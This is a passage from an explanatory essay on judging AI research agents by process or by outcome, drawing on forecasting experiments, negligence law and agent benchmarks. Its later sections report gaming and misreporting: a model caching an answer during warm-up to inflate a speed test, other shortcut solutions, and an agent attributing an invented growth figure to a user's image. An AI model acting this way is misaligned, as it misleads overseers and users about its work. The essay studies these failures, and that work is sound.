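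The researchers recruited 1,850 people, nearly all of them graduates, and gave them a 90-minute online course. It covered practices such as starting from how often similar events have happened, searching for information, updating forecasts and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of accountability. About two-thirds of the participants worked in teams and the rest worked alone.

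| Group | Judged on | Feedback during the season |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy, measured by the Brier score | An accuracy score each time a question closed, about three times a month |
| Process | How they made and explained their forecasts | A monthly process score, plus examples of good explanations |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and process equally | Both |

Half of the process score came from four habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three seasons: updating forecasts often, including links in explanations, clicking on news stories, and writing explanations for others to read. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied what the course taught. On average, about 11 people rated each one.

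The team measured accuracy by averaging the forecasts within each group and scoring the averages on 135 questions. It used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the outcome and process groups was too large to attribute to chance, and it grew as the season went on.

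The difference was much smaller among individual forecasters. Those judged on process scored 0.018 worse than those judged on outcomes, and the difference on a second measure of accuracy could have been due to chance. The two groups did about equally well on questions that opened early in the season. The outcome group did better on later ones, which suggests that it was learning more from experience. The hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group throughout.

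The gap between the group averages was 0.053, about three times the gap between individuals. The more people's mistakes differ, the more an average of their forecasts beats a typical forecaster. The process group may therefore have made more similar mistakes, as one would expect if its members were conforming to what a good forecaster is supposed to do. This is only a possibility, because the two comparisons weight questions and days differently.

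Being judged did seem to help. In a separate comparison, forecasters judged on outcomes scored 0.282, while those who weren't judged scored 0.411 (lower is better). The team concluded that judging people on outcomes had improved accuracy about twice as much as judging them on process. That estimate is shaky because it combines two experiments that recruited people in different ways, and the forecasters who weren't judged had also received no training or feedback.

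### Did the recommended practices work?

Forecasters could tick which of the course's ten practices they had used, and ticked 1.6 per explanation on average. In all three groups, people who ticked more were more accurate. The process group had the strongest reason to follow the practices, and the team reports that the process and hybrid groups followed them more diligently. But the process group was the least accurate.

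The team found that each extra practice per explanation was associated with an improvement of 0.040 in a rescaled accuracy score, while being in the process group was associated with a loss of 0.098. A forecaster in the process group would therefore have had to use about 2.5 more practices per explanation than one in the outcome group to be equally accurate.

The most likely explanation is that the practices were partly a sign of good forecasters and not only a cause of good forecasts. Curious, careful people look up how often similar events have happened, but they also do many other things that aren't on any list, and paying people to use the list doesn't make them curious. Forecasters also reported their own use of the practices, and the practices and groups together explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Anyone who bases a process score for research agents on what the best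 ones do should expect the same problem.

### Who helped other forecasters more?

The process group did better at sharing what it knew. The people who rated explanations also made their own forecasts, and could record when an explanation changed their mind. This happened 10.6% of the time with explanations from the process group, 9.9% with the hybrid group and 8.2% with the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made the rater's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was the same whichever group the explanation came from.

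So for every thousand times someone read an explanation, the process group's work led to about 90 improved forecasts and the outcome group's to about 70. That difference benefits an organisation whose members rely on one another's work. Readers also rated the process group's explanations as more useful, but that advantage disappeared once the team adjusted for their greater length and the number of practices they used.

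This matters for research agents because their reports are meant to inform other people. An agent that is right slightly less often may still be the better assistant if it shows the manager why the Texas order overrides the text of the non-compete rule. But it may also be more dangerous when it is wrong, since a reader is more likely to believe it.

### How far to trust the tournament

The team tested only one version of each kind of accountability, and says that different guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. That group heard about its performance once a month, and for the first three months its feedback on explanations consisted of other people's good examples. The published sample letter tells process forecasters that accuracy will decide their score, which is probably a drafting mistake. If forecasters received that version, it would have made the difference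 between the groups less clear.

More people also left the process group. Among people working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. If those who left were unusually good or bad forecasters, their leaving could have affected the comparison.

The conditions were also close to ideal for learning from results. Over ten months, forecasters faced more than a hundred questions that closed with a definite answer. The team leaves open whether its findings would hold where people get less feedback, and suggests that process accountability may work best where standard practices are more closely tied to good results. Even the process group could see how its questions had turned out, so the experiment can't show what happens when nobody learns the answers for years.

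### Measures that misfire

Holmström's later work with Paul Milgrom explains why rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. Suppose a salesperson has to sell products and look after the firm's reputation with customers. The firm can count sales exactly but can measure reputation only roughly. A strong reward for sales draws the salesperson's time away from looking after reputation. The firm can respond by rewarding reputation too, even with a poor measure, or by rewarding sales less. If it can't measure reputation at all and the two tasks compete directly for time, it may do best not to reward sales.

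Another problem arises when workers can raise the measure without doing the job. Wells Fargo rewarded its branch managers for selling existing customers more products, and checked their figures daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Those accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. It paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees were fired or resigned, and its reputation suffered badly. Though not strictly a process measure, the number of accounts opened resembles one because opening an account is a step towards the bank's real aim, a profitable relationship with the customer.

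In the early 2000s, the official quality measures for US hospitals included the share of pneumonia patients who received an antibiotic within four hours of arriving. The target was based on evidence that older patients treated sooner were less likely to die. But doctors can't always tell pneumonia from heart failure or other lung problems within four hours. Some emergency departments began giving antibiotics to patients who turned out not to have pneumonia, which exposed them to side effects for no benefit. The bodies responsible extended the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

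Treating patients quickly was good practice when they clearly had pneumonia. The measure failed because it rewarded speed and gave no credit for the time doctors spent confirming the diagnosis. A research agent's process score could fail in the same way if it counted searches but ignored whether the agent understood what it found.

Measuring results also causes problems. After a US law held schools accountable for test scores, investigators found cheating at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined, where teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Holmström concludes that firms should usually avoid strong financial rewards and rely more on other tools, such as rules and job design.

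### Does a prescribed method make analysts more accurate?

Process is easiest to score when there is an official method to compare the work with. Intelligence agencies have several, and the best known is probably the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and all the evidence, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

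The method sounds sensible, and agencies taught it for years without much testing. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned it with colleagues who used no set method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. However, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by more than half.

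The tournament's own training course improved accuracy in earlier seasons, but in the fourth season, the average forecast of people judged on outcomes was no better with training (0.277) than without it (0.269). A method can be good advice and still be a poor grading standard, because its benefit may be small or depend on who uses it.

### When does each kind work better?

The evidence favours judging people on results when there are many similar questions, the answers come quickly and nobody is sure which method is best. The forecasting tournament met all of these conditions. Judging people on process works better when results are rare or depend mostly on luck, and when an established procedure reliably produces good results. It also has an advantage when other people have to use the reasoning. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the choice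 as a trade-off between the control that process accountability strengthens and the innovation that outcome accountability encourages.

Using both kinds of score seems worthwhile where both are available. The hybrid group lost little or no accuracy compared with the outcome group, and its explanations changed almost as many minds as the process group's. The team tried only an equal split, so the best weighting is unknown.

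Several of the reasons for judging people on process are weaker for AI. Blaming an analyst for bad luck can be unfair and demoralizing, but there is little reason to expect it to demoralize a research agent. The employer in Holmström's model watches the work partly to protect the worker from risk. Training an agent to maximize its average reward in effect trains it to be risk neutral, and an employer who can measure results can judge a risk-neutral worker on those alone. An agent can also practise on thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a forecaster sees in ten months, so luck is more likely to average out.

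Other differences favour process. The Good Judgment Project had to infer diligence from clicks, links and written explanations, whereas an overseer with an agent's trace could check whether the agent looked for court rulings on the question, which is far more specific than counting its searches. Patil and colleagues observe that in political debates people tend to demand results from those they distrust and judge those they trust on process. Overseers of AI agents may do the opposite, because they have good reason to want to see how an agent they distrust works.

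The problem of conformity may carry over to AI agents. Prat's auditors distort their answers because they want to look able. An agent can distort its answers without that motive if its training rewards steps that look good to a grader, and some agents do learn to game rewards for process. The tournament gives only limited guidance here, because its forecasters were volunteers who had modest incentives and did not know the exact scoring formula, while training can adjust an agent to its score over many thousands of attempts.

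## How much research is enough?

Even a diligent agent has to stop researching at some point. If a process score always rewarded one more search, an agent asked about non-compete clauses could keep rechecking the Code, the Federal Register and the court databases without ever answering. Judges long ago had to set a similar limit on physical precautions, and the best-known rule comes from a case about a sunken barge.

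### Hand's formula

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker and sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but their crews didn't know she was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether her owner was at fault for leaving her unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the injury *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

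*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner lost a third of its claim for the sinking. But he also considered the burden on the bargee, who "must go ashore at times".

For a research agent, a search is a precaution against a wrong answer. Decision theorists would judge it by its value of information, which is the amount by which seeing the result is expected to improve the decision. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong answer costs *L*, and a search exposes an existing error with probability *d*, after which the agent corrects it. The expected loss is *pL* without the search and *p*(1 − *d*)*L* with it, so the value of the search is

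*pL* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* = *pdL*

The agent should search if the cost is less than *pdL*. The search lowers the probability of harm by *pd*, so this rule has the same form as Hand's test, with *P* as the part of the risk that the precaution removes. The two tests agree only if the agent counts the user's loss as its own.

### A $10,000 question

Suppose a wrong answer would cost an employer $10,000 and the agent's current answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the answer is wrong, each search has an independent 40% chance of exposing the error. Searches never raise false alarms. The first search is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $200.

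If that search finds nothing, the agent should become more confident. Of 1,000 such answers, 50 are wrong. The first search exposes 20 of them, which leaves 30 wrong answers among the 980 that passed, or 3.06%. A second search exposes 12 of those 30 and leaves 18 among 968. After *n* clean searches, the chance of error is

*p*ₙ = 0.05 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.95)

| Clean searches so far | Chance the answer is wrong | Value of the next search |
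|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $200 |
| 1 | 3.06% | $122 |
| 2 | 1.86% | $74 |
| 5 | 0.41% | $16 |
| 9 | 0.053% | $2.12 |
| 10 | 0.032% | $1.27 |

At $2 a search, the tenth is still worth running and the eleventh isn't, so the agent should stop after ten clean searches. Each clean result lowers the value of the next search, so searches after the eleventh would be worth even less and couldn't justify running it. The ten searches cost at most $20 and cut the expected loss from $500 to about $3.

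If each search used $200 of a person's time, the first would barely break even and a second would lose $78 on average.

### What the example leaves out

Real searches are rarely independent. Suppose half of the errors are undetectable by this kind of search, perhaps because the court ruling isn't in the database, and each search has an 80% chance of exposing any other error. The first search still catches 40% of errors and is worth $200. But the second is worth $41, the third $8 and the fourth $1.64, so the agent should stop after three. The chance of error then stays at about 2.6% however often the agent repeats the search. An agent that ran ten searches and treated them as independent would put the chance at 0.03%, about eighty times too low. The agent would do better to try a different source, as the agent in the non-compete example did when it turned from the Federal Register to court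 rulings.

There is evidence that when some of an agent's searches fail, the others tend to fail too. Liu and Zhu's *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) followed six agents through 830 hard questions, using a fixed collection of documents in which people had marked the relevant ones. The agents mostly found what they needed early or not at all. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful runs, but on average they found their last new piece of evidence less than seven searches later.

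The agent may not know the stakes either. If a wrong answer costs only $100, the first search is worth exactly its $2 price. If it costs $1 million, the agent should stop after nineteen clean searches, only nine more than the original ten for stakes a hundred times higher. Overestimating the stakes therefore adds little expense. An agent that assumes $1 million when the truth is $10,000 wastes about $18, while one that assumes $10,000 when the truth is $1 million incurs an avoidable expected loss of about $300.

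Alternatively, the agent could ask the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a method that weighs the expected gain from a question against the burden of answering it. They criticize fixed confidence thresholds because the right threshold varies with the stakes. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

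If each search also delays a decision at a cost of $10, the effective price of a search is $12 and the agent should stop after six. Running all ten at once avoids most of the delay and costs $20, compared with an average of about $19 for running them one at a time and stopping if one finds an error. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes whether an agent should keep searching after it has asked a busy human a question. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the human's fee and the expected wait. The best policy is to stop after a certain number of failed searches.

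### Custom as a defence

Courts often measure reasonable care by what careful people in the same line of work usually do. If those habits formed when a search cost $200, one search would have been reasonable. An agent that stopped after one search would meet this standard but leave an expected loss of $300. Nine more searches, costing $18 in total, would have reduced that loss to about $3.

Hand dealt with a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (Second Circuit, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, and each lost a barge in the gale that followed. The government broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but the tugs' radios, which belonged to their captains, weren't working. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The tugs' owner could point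 out that most companies did not supply radios.

Hand held the owner liable anyway. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it could warn a captain of dangers he had no other way to discover. Hand accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

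The ruling didn't have to go that far, since there was no settled custom to overrule. One company supplied radios and the rest left it to their crews. In the *Anna C* case, Hand accepted that custom might decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. Courts also tend to give more weight to custom in the professions, with some exceptions. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine pressure test for glaucoma, even though standard practice didn't require one at that age.

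One reason not to raise the standard too quickly is that a cheap search can lead to larger expenses. If a lawyer has to spend an hour reading the results of ten searches, those searches cost far more than $2 each. False alarms also add to the cost. If 1% of searches raised a false alarm, and each false alarm cost $100 to clear up, the effective price would be about $3 per search and the agent should stop after nine. Still, a lawyer who can hand the searching and most of the reading to an agent is in much the same position as a tug owner who could buy a radio.

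### A standard of care for AI agents

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose holding AI systems to objective standards of behaviour. In practice, the people and companies that design and use the systems would bear the duty. In general, nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent", and a company that uses AI for work requiring the highest care, such as acting as a trustee, would still owe that level of care. This keeps the standard from falling below the human one, and *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that it should sometimes be higher.

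But Ayres and Balkin think courts should compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless researcher. The law expects a journalist to investigate before publishing, they write, whereas a language model generates text on request. That distinction is weaker for agents that do search and read sources. A design test could still cover diligence, because a developer chooses how many searches an agent may run and what makes it stop. Ayres and Balkin also expect users to take reasonable steps to check what they publish, at least until such systems rarely make things up.

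*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) disputes part of this approach. It cites experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and argues that the law should sometimes treat an AI's actions as intentional. This matters less for poor research, since negligence doesn't require intent. A more serious difficulty is that negligence law normally covers only foreseeable harm, and a developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen how an opaque system would go wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* replies that accepting this defence whenever the chain of events was novel or obscure would misplace responsibility. The defence looks weak for research agents anyway, because they are known to give wrong answers sometimes.

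The main alternative is strict liability, under which whoever deploys an AI pays for the harm it does, however careful they were. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, compares this to the rule that owners of farm animals pay for any damage the animals do. In the $10,000 example, a company that had to pay for every wrong answer would choose ten searches without a court having to calculate that number, while one that only had to match a careful human could stop after one. But strict liability, like an outcome score, works only when somebody discovers that the answer was wrong. It also makes the company pay for mistakes that no search could have caught.

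### Do agents stop at the right time?

Agents can search too long or stop too early, and sometimes a small change of model turns one error into the other. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested two small Qwen models on questions that require several facts. The 3-billion-parameter model kept searching until it reached its limit of eight rounds on 78% to 88% of questions. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before an automatic checker had found support for every fact needed. On one set of 511 questions, making it continue until the checker was satisfied or it reached the limit raised its accuracy from 16% to 32%. Making it always continue to the limit gave 31%, so searching further after the checker was satisfied didn't help.

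Much stronger models can also stop too soon. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping for the best of 2,112 products, spread over 88 pages of results. On a neutral site, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of runs. When the site promoted other products through tactics such as sponsored listings, the agent failed in all 50 runs, each time buying an acceptable product after viewing only the first page. Many searches for information also rely on a ranking that someone else controls.

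Agents can also end research projects early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis and a way to falsify it, then stopped after about 65 seconds without running any experiment. According to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tend to settle on the first explanation that looks defensible. When an outside program kept them from finishing, they did more work, though in one run the answer stayed the same.

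At the other extreme, some agents keep searching for answers that don't exist. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions the models declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped gaining accuracy at about seven searches and declined fewer unanswerable questions as its search limit rose.

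An agent may keep searching even when it recognizes that its searches are useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When forced to answer, it got 114 right. The basic instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions, so the agents may have seen no downside to continuing. However, telling smaller models about the limit mostly made them wait until the last action to answer.

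Among Liu and Zhu's agents, the number of searches was a poor guide to quality. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, got 74.1% right with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, got 38.0% with a median of 33. An agent often searches for a long time because it hasn't found the answer. Liu and Zhu also report that 77% to 94% of searches added no new evidence, but some of those may still have been worth running. In the $10,000 example, every search is worth its $2 cost even though more than 99% of them find nothing.

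### Teaching agents when to stop

Zhang and colleagues told agents in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row, but the models followed this rule only partly or not at all. Stating a price per search had little more effect on the smaller models, which still answered at the deadline. The rule worked when the surrounding program enforced it, by counting the results the agent itself judged useless and forcing it to answer after the fifth in a row. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across several kinds of search failure from 50% to 60%.

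An agent can use a count of useless results to decide when to abandon a source, but not to decide whether it has done enough research. Before each step of a project begins, *Don't Stop Early* (2026) sets out what evidence that step needs. Roh and Han's checker similarly uses a list of required facts written from the question alone. Such a list is limited by its author's knowledge of the subject. For the non-compete question, it would have to include "no court has set the rule aside", which the careless agent didn't think of.

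Some methods apply the value of information more directly. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 with a stopping rule of this kind on 60 questions about a fictional collection of documents. The agent made 63% as many searches as a system that always searched once, and declined to answer if it was still too uncertain when it stopped. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) ends a search after several unhelpful results in a row, and prompts one more step when recent results were useful but the model still isn't confident in the right answer. The second check requires knowing the right answer, so it suits training better than live use.

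Models can also be trained to make this decision themselves. *CaRT* (2025) trains agents to choose at each step between continuing and giving a final answer. Subtracting points for every search can teach a model to stop searching altogether. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a bonus for the share of steps in which the model made the right choice about searching, but only when the final answer is correct. It counts a search as needless if the model gives the same answer without it, and a step without a search as a mistake if another model finds the step wrong. Needless searches fell to 2.3% of all searches, from over 27% in earlier systems. Even in the best case, 29% of the steps without a search were wrong.

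This definition of a needless search would penalize the diligent agent in the $10,000 example. Its first answer is right 95% of the time, and in those cases all ten searches only confirm it. Wu and colleagues judge each search by what it turned out to add, which is the kind of hindsight the US Supreme Court warned judges against in *Strickland*. Hand's test depends instead on what one could expect the search to catch before the agent ran it. To apply it, an overseer needs estimates of how often the agent's first answers are wrong and how often a search exposes the error. The overseer could estimate the second by planting known errors in a sample of answers and counting how many each kind of search finds.

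## How are agents' investigations scored, and do the scores predict good answers?

A trace can run to hundreds of steps, so an overseer grading it has to reduce it to a few numbers. The most detailed attempt to do this for commercial research agents is *MiroEval*, which uses a language model to grade the trace. Its developer, the AI company MiroMind, collected reports from 13 agents in March 2026. All 13 answered 70 written questions, and ten also answered 30 questions that came with images or documents.

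### From trace to score

Raw traces are long and repetitive, and every company records them differently. *MiroEval* first splits each trace into single-purpose steps, such as planning, searching, inspecting a source, drawing an interim conclusion or correcting a mistake. It then works out which steps depend on which and lists the main findings the agent reached along the way.

One question was which companies hire the most graduates from China's leading universities. The trace of MiroThinker-H1, MiroMind's best agent, condenses to eight steps: plan, search, read, search, read, analyze, verify and synthesize. The agent's main findings were that the public figures were incomplete and that many universities mixed company jobs with government ones. It concluded that the evidence supported a list of likely major employers but not a top-ten ranking. Two other MiroMind agents searched more and then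 made claims that went beyond what they had found.

The judge scores each trace on five qualities. Breadth is the range of sources and subtopics, and depth is how far the agent followed up what it found. Refinement means improving earlier conclusions as new evidence comes in. Critical thinking includes weighing how reliable the sources are, and efficiency means avoiding repeated searches and pages the agent never uses. Agents generally did better on breadth than on depth. Anthropic's agent, for example, had the highest breadth score of any agent (79.1 out of 100) but scored only 58.8 on depth.

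The judge then compares the findings in the trace with those in the report, in both directions. One mark shows how many of the agent's findings reached the report. Another, for traceability, shows how far the report's conclusions can be linked back to the trace. A third mark covers whether the agent noticed and resolved conflicts between its sources. The process score combines the average for the five qualities with the average for these three marks:

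*S*(process) = *α* × *S*(qualities) + (1 − *α*) × *S*(agreement with report)

The published scores imply that *α* is 0.5. MiroThinker-H1 got 70.4 for the five qualities and 78.9 for agreement, so its process score is 74.7. These are the results on the written questions:

| Agent | Five qualities | Agreement with report | Traceability alone | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
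| OpenAI Deep Research | 72.0 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 73.1 | 78.6 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 59.4 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 66.6 | 70.4 | 56.3 | 68.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.2 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| ChatGLM Agent | 64.2 | 67.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 46.8 | 64.2 | 70.6 |
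| Manus-1.6-Max | 60.8 | 67.6 | 51.3 | 64.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 70.2 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 61.1 | 66.5 |
| Grok | 56.1 | 60.4 | 42.2 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| Doubao | 53.9 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 53.1 | 64.6 |

The outcome is the average of two scores for the report. A judge scores its quality, including coverage, insight and clarity. A separate agent searches for evidence on each factual claim and calculates the share that are correct.

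### Claims that don't come from the research

The best traceability score was 63.3, and nine of the 13 agents scored below 55. Every agent scored higher for including its findings in the report than for traceability, with scores between 59.6 and 87.0. So agents mostly reported what they had found, but they also added a good deal that they hadn't found. A judge assigned these scores without counting claims, so a score of 63.3 doesn't mean that 63.3% of the claims were traceable.

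The extra material could come from the model's memory or from steps missing from the trace, or it could be made up. A user supplied an image that ranked 50 fast-growing software companies but gave no growth rates. ChatGLM Agent reported that the top company, Cursor, had grown by 1000%, and attributed the figure to the image. Material from memory may well be true. An agent that remembered the Texas order from its training could correctly tell the manager that the non-compete rule is not in force, but the manager would have no source to check.

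Qwen's agent had the third-highest average for the five qualities, but it got the lowest mark for carrying its findings into the report, and its outcome ranked ninth. It seems to have investigated well but made poor use of the results.

### What does the 0.88 correlation show?

*MiroEval* reports a correlation of 0.88 between the process score and the outcome (1 would mean the points fall on a straight line) and concludes that process reliably predicts outcome. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.86.

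That correlation compares agents by their average scores over many questions, but the personnel manager has one report from one agent and wants to know whether to trust that report. An agent built on a stronger language model may both investigate and write better, which would produce a high correlation even if extra care on a particular question made no difference to the answer. A process score would help the manager only if it separated an agent's good answers from its bad ones, and *MiroEval* has no figures on that. The correlation is also based on only thirteen agents. If they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.96.

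Half of the process score measures how well the trace and the report agree, so an agent that writes a muddled report loses marks on both of the scores being compared. With the five qualities alone, the correlation falls to 0.78.

Three of the four agents with the best outcomes come from MiroMind, which designed the test and modelled most of its questions on ones that users had asked MiroMind's own product. Without those three agents, the correlation is 0.77. Leaving out OpenAI's agent as well lowers it to 0.61 among the remaining nine, which is weak enough to be due to chance. The test therefore shows fairly clearly that the four strongest agents investigate better than the rest, but it gives little evidence about the order of the others.

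All three judges were OpenAI models: GPT-5.1 for report quality, GPT-5.2 for process and GPT-5-mini for factual claims. Any shared bias toward a certain style of work would raise the correlation. MiroMind regraded six agents with Google's Gemini models, which raised the process scores by 17 to 21 points but left the overall ranking unchanged. Five volunteers also ranked ten agents on five questions, and their ranking agreed closely with *MiroEval*'s. But they saw the report and the trace together and gave one overall ranking, so this doesn't test the process score separately.

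The process score tracks the accuracy of claims more closely than the table's outcome column suggests. Across the 13 agents, its correlation is 0.85 with the share of claims that were right, but only 0.66 with report quality. Kimi's agent had the second-best report quality, at 75.7, but only 65.4% of its claims were right, one of the lowest shares. Its process score was also below average, so a reader impressed by the report would have had some warning from the trace.

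### Grading with the answer in hand

*TRACE* grades whole traces on questions with known answers, and makes a right answer a condition of getting any marks. With its standard weights, the score for a trace is

*U* = *A* × √(*E* × *C*)

*A* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *E* is efficiency, and *C* is the average of two other scores, grounding and robustness. Grounding measures how well the cited evidence supports each claim, and drops sharply if even one claim has no support. Robustness starts at 1 and falls as the agent needs more steps to recover from misleading information planted in the task.

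These are the results for five of the nine agents on the 500 main questions. The last column is the published score multiplied by the share of right answers.

| Agent | Right answers | Published score | Score with wrong answers as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| WebSailor-V2 | 62.5% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
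| AgentFounder | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.49 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was right more often than AgentFounder but scored much lower, mainly because it was less efficient. *TRACE* presents this as evidence that accuracy alone is misleading. But the published scores don't follow the formula. Under the formula, a perfect trace scores about 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so an agent's average can't be much higher than its share of right answers. OpenAI's agent was right 78.2% of the time but averages 0.85, so the published averages must leave out wrong answers. Including them shrinks AgentFounder's lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 from 0.16 to 0.06.

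Even when applied as written, the formula gives zero to any agent that was wrong, however carefully it investigated. The efficiency score also depends on hindsight, because a step counts as informative only if it brings the agent closer in meaning to the known answer than any earlier step did. An agent that sensibly searched the Federal Register for a repeal and found none would get no credit for that search. Two uninformative steps in a row incur an extra penalty.

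The robustness score did not predict accuracy in the one direct test of whether it does. *TRACE* compared two agents on 100 questions with planted traps. Accuracy was 21.2 percentage points lower than on the main questions for the agent with a robustness score of 0.81, and 20.7 points lower for the agent with a score of 0.65. If the score measured resistance to misleading information, the higher-scoring agent should have lost less accuracy.

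*TRACE* also includes a test for comparing agents when right answers are too rare to rank them. On 50 very hard questions, AgentFounder and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved two without help. The test then showed each agent the opening part of a worked solution and measured how much it needed to succeed 90% of the time. AgentFounder needed 22% of the solution on average and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 35%. The method requires a worked solution, so it can't be used on a question that nobody has answered.

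### Scores from test results

Some research tasks come with an automatic test that the agent can run after every change, for example when the aim is to make a program faster. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, used 36 such tasks to score the process without a judge. They ran seven models three times on each task, 756 runs in all, at a cost of about $100,000. Each test result lies between 0 and 1, and three process scores come from the sequence of results:

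- **Framing** is high if the agent reaches good results early in the run.
- **Execution** is high if its changes run and give correct output, with a deduction for failed attempts to build the program.
- **Feedback control** is high if the agent keeps its best result to the end and recovers quickly after a change that makes things worse.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final results (0.663 and 0.652) and the same framing score. But GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 vs. 0.889), and Gemini scored higher on feedback control (0.920 vs. 0.858). A developer who saw only the final results would not know that the two models needed different improvements.

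These scores are less useful for predicting results. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on final results, framing and execution, but framing is computed from the same tests as the final result, so the two will agree to some extent. Feedback control is more independent of the final result, and LongCat-2.0 came first on it despite having the second-worst final results. As Li and colleagues point out, an agent that tries few things has few setbacks to recover from. LongCat-2.0 averaged about five tested rounds per run, compared with nearly twelve for Claude Opus 4.7.

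Any flaw in the tests also affects a score computed from them. On a task that asked for a faster way to compute a digital fingerprint, Gemini 3.1 Pro stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began. Its best result rose by 0.620, though the calculation was no faster. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the best solution from each set of three runs and found such shortcuts in 16 of 252 solutions. A reader can spot them in the trace or the code, but they look like excellent work if only the test results are checked.

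Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's earlier investigation helped it. Around the middle of a run, they copied the agent and the program it had written so far, but not its memory or notes. They then compared the copy's next change with the original's. On 32 tasks, six of the seven models scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher on average with their memory. Kimi-K2.7-Code did slightly worse with its memory, mainly because a few of its unfinished changes scored zero. This is better evidence than a correlation between agents, because the two versions differ only in what they remember of the investigation.

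### Choosing good experiments

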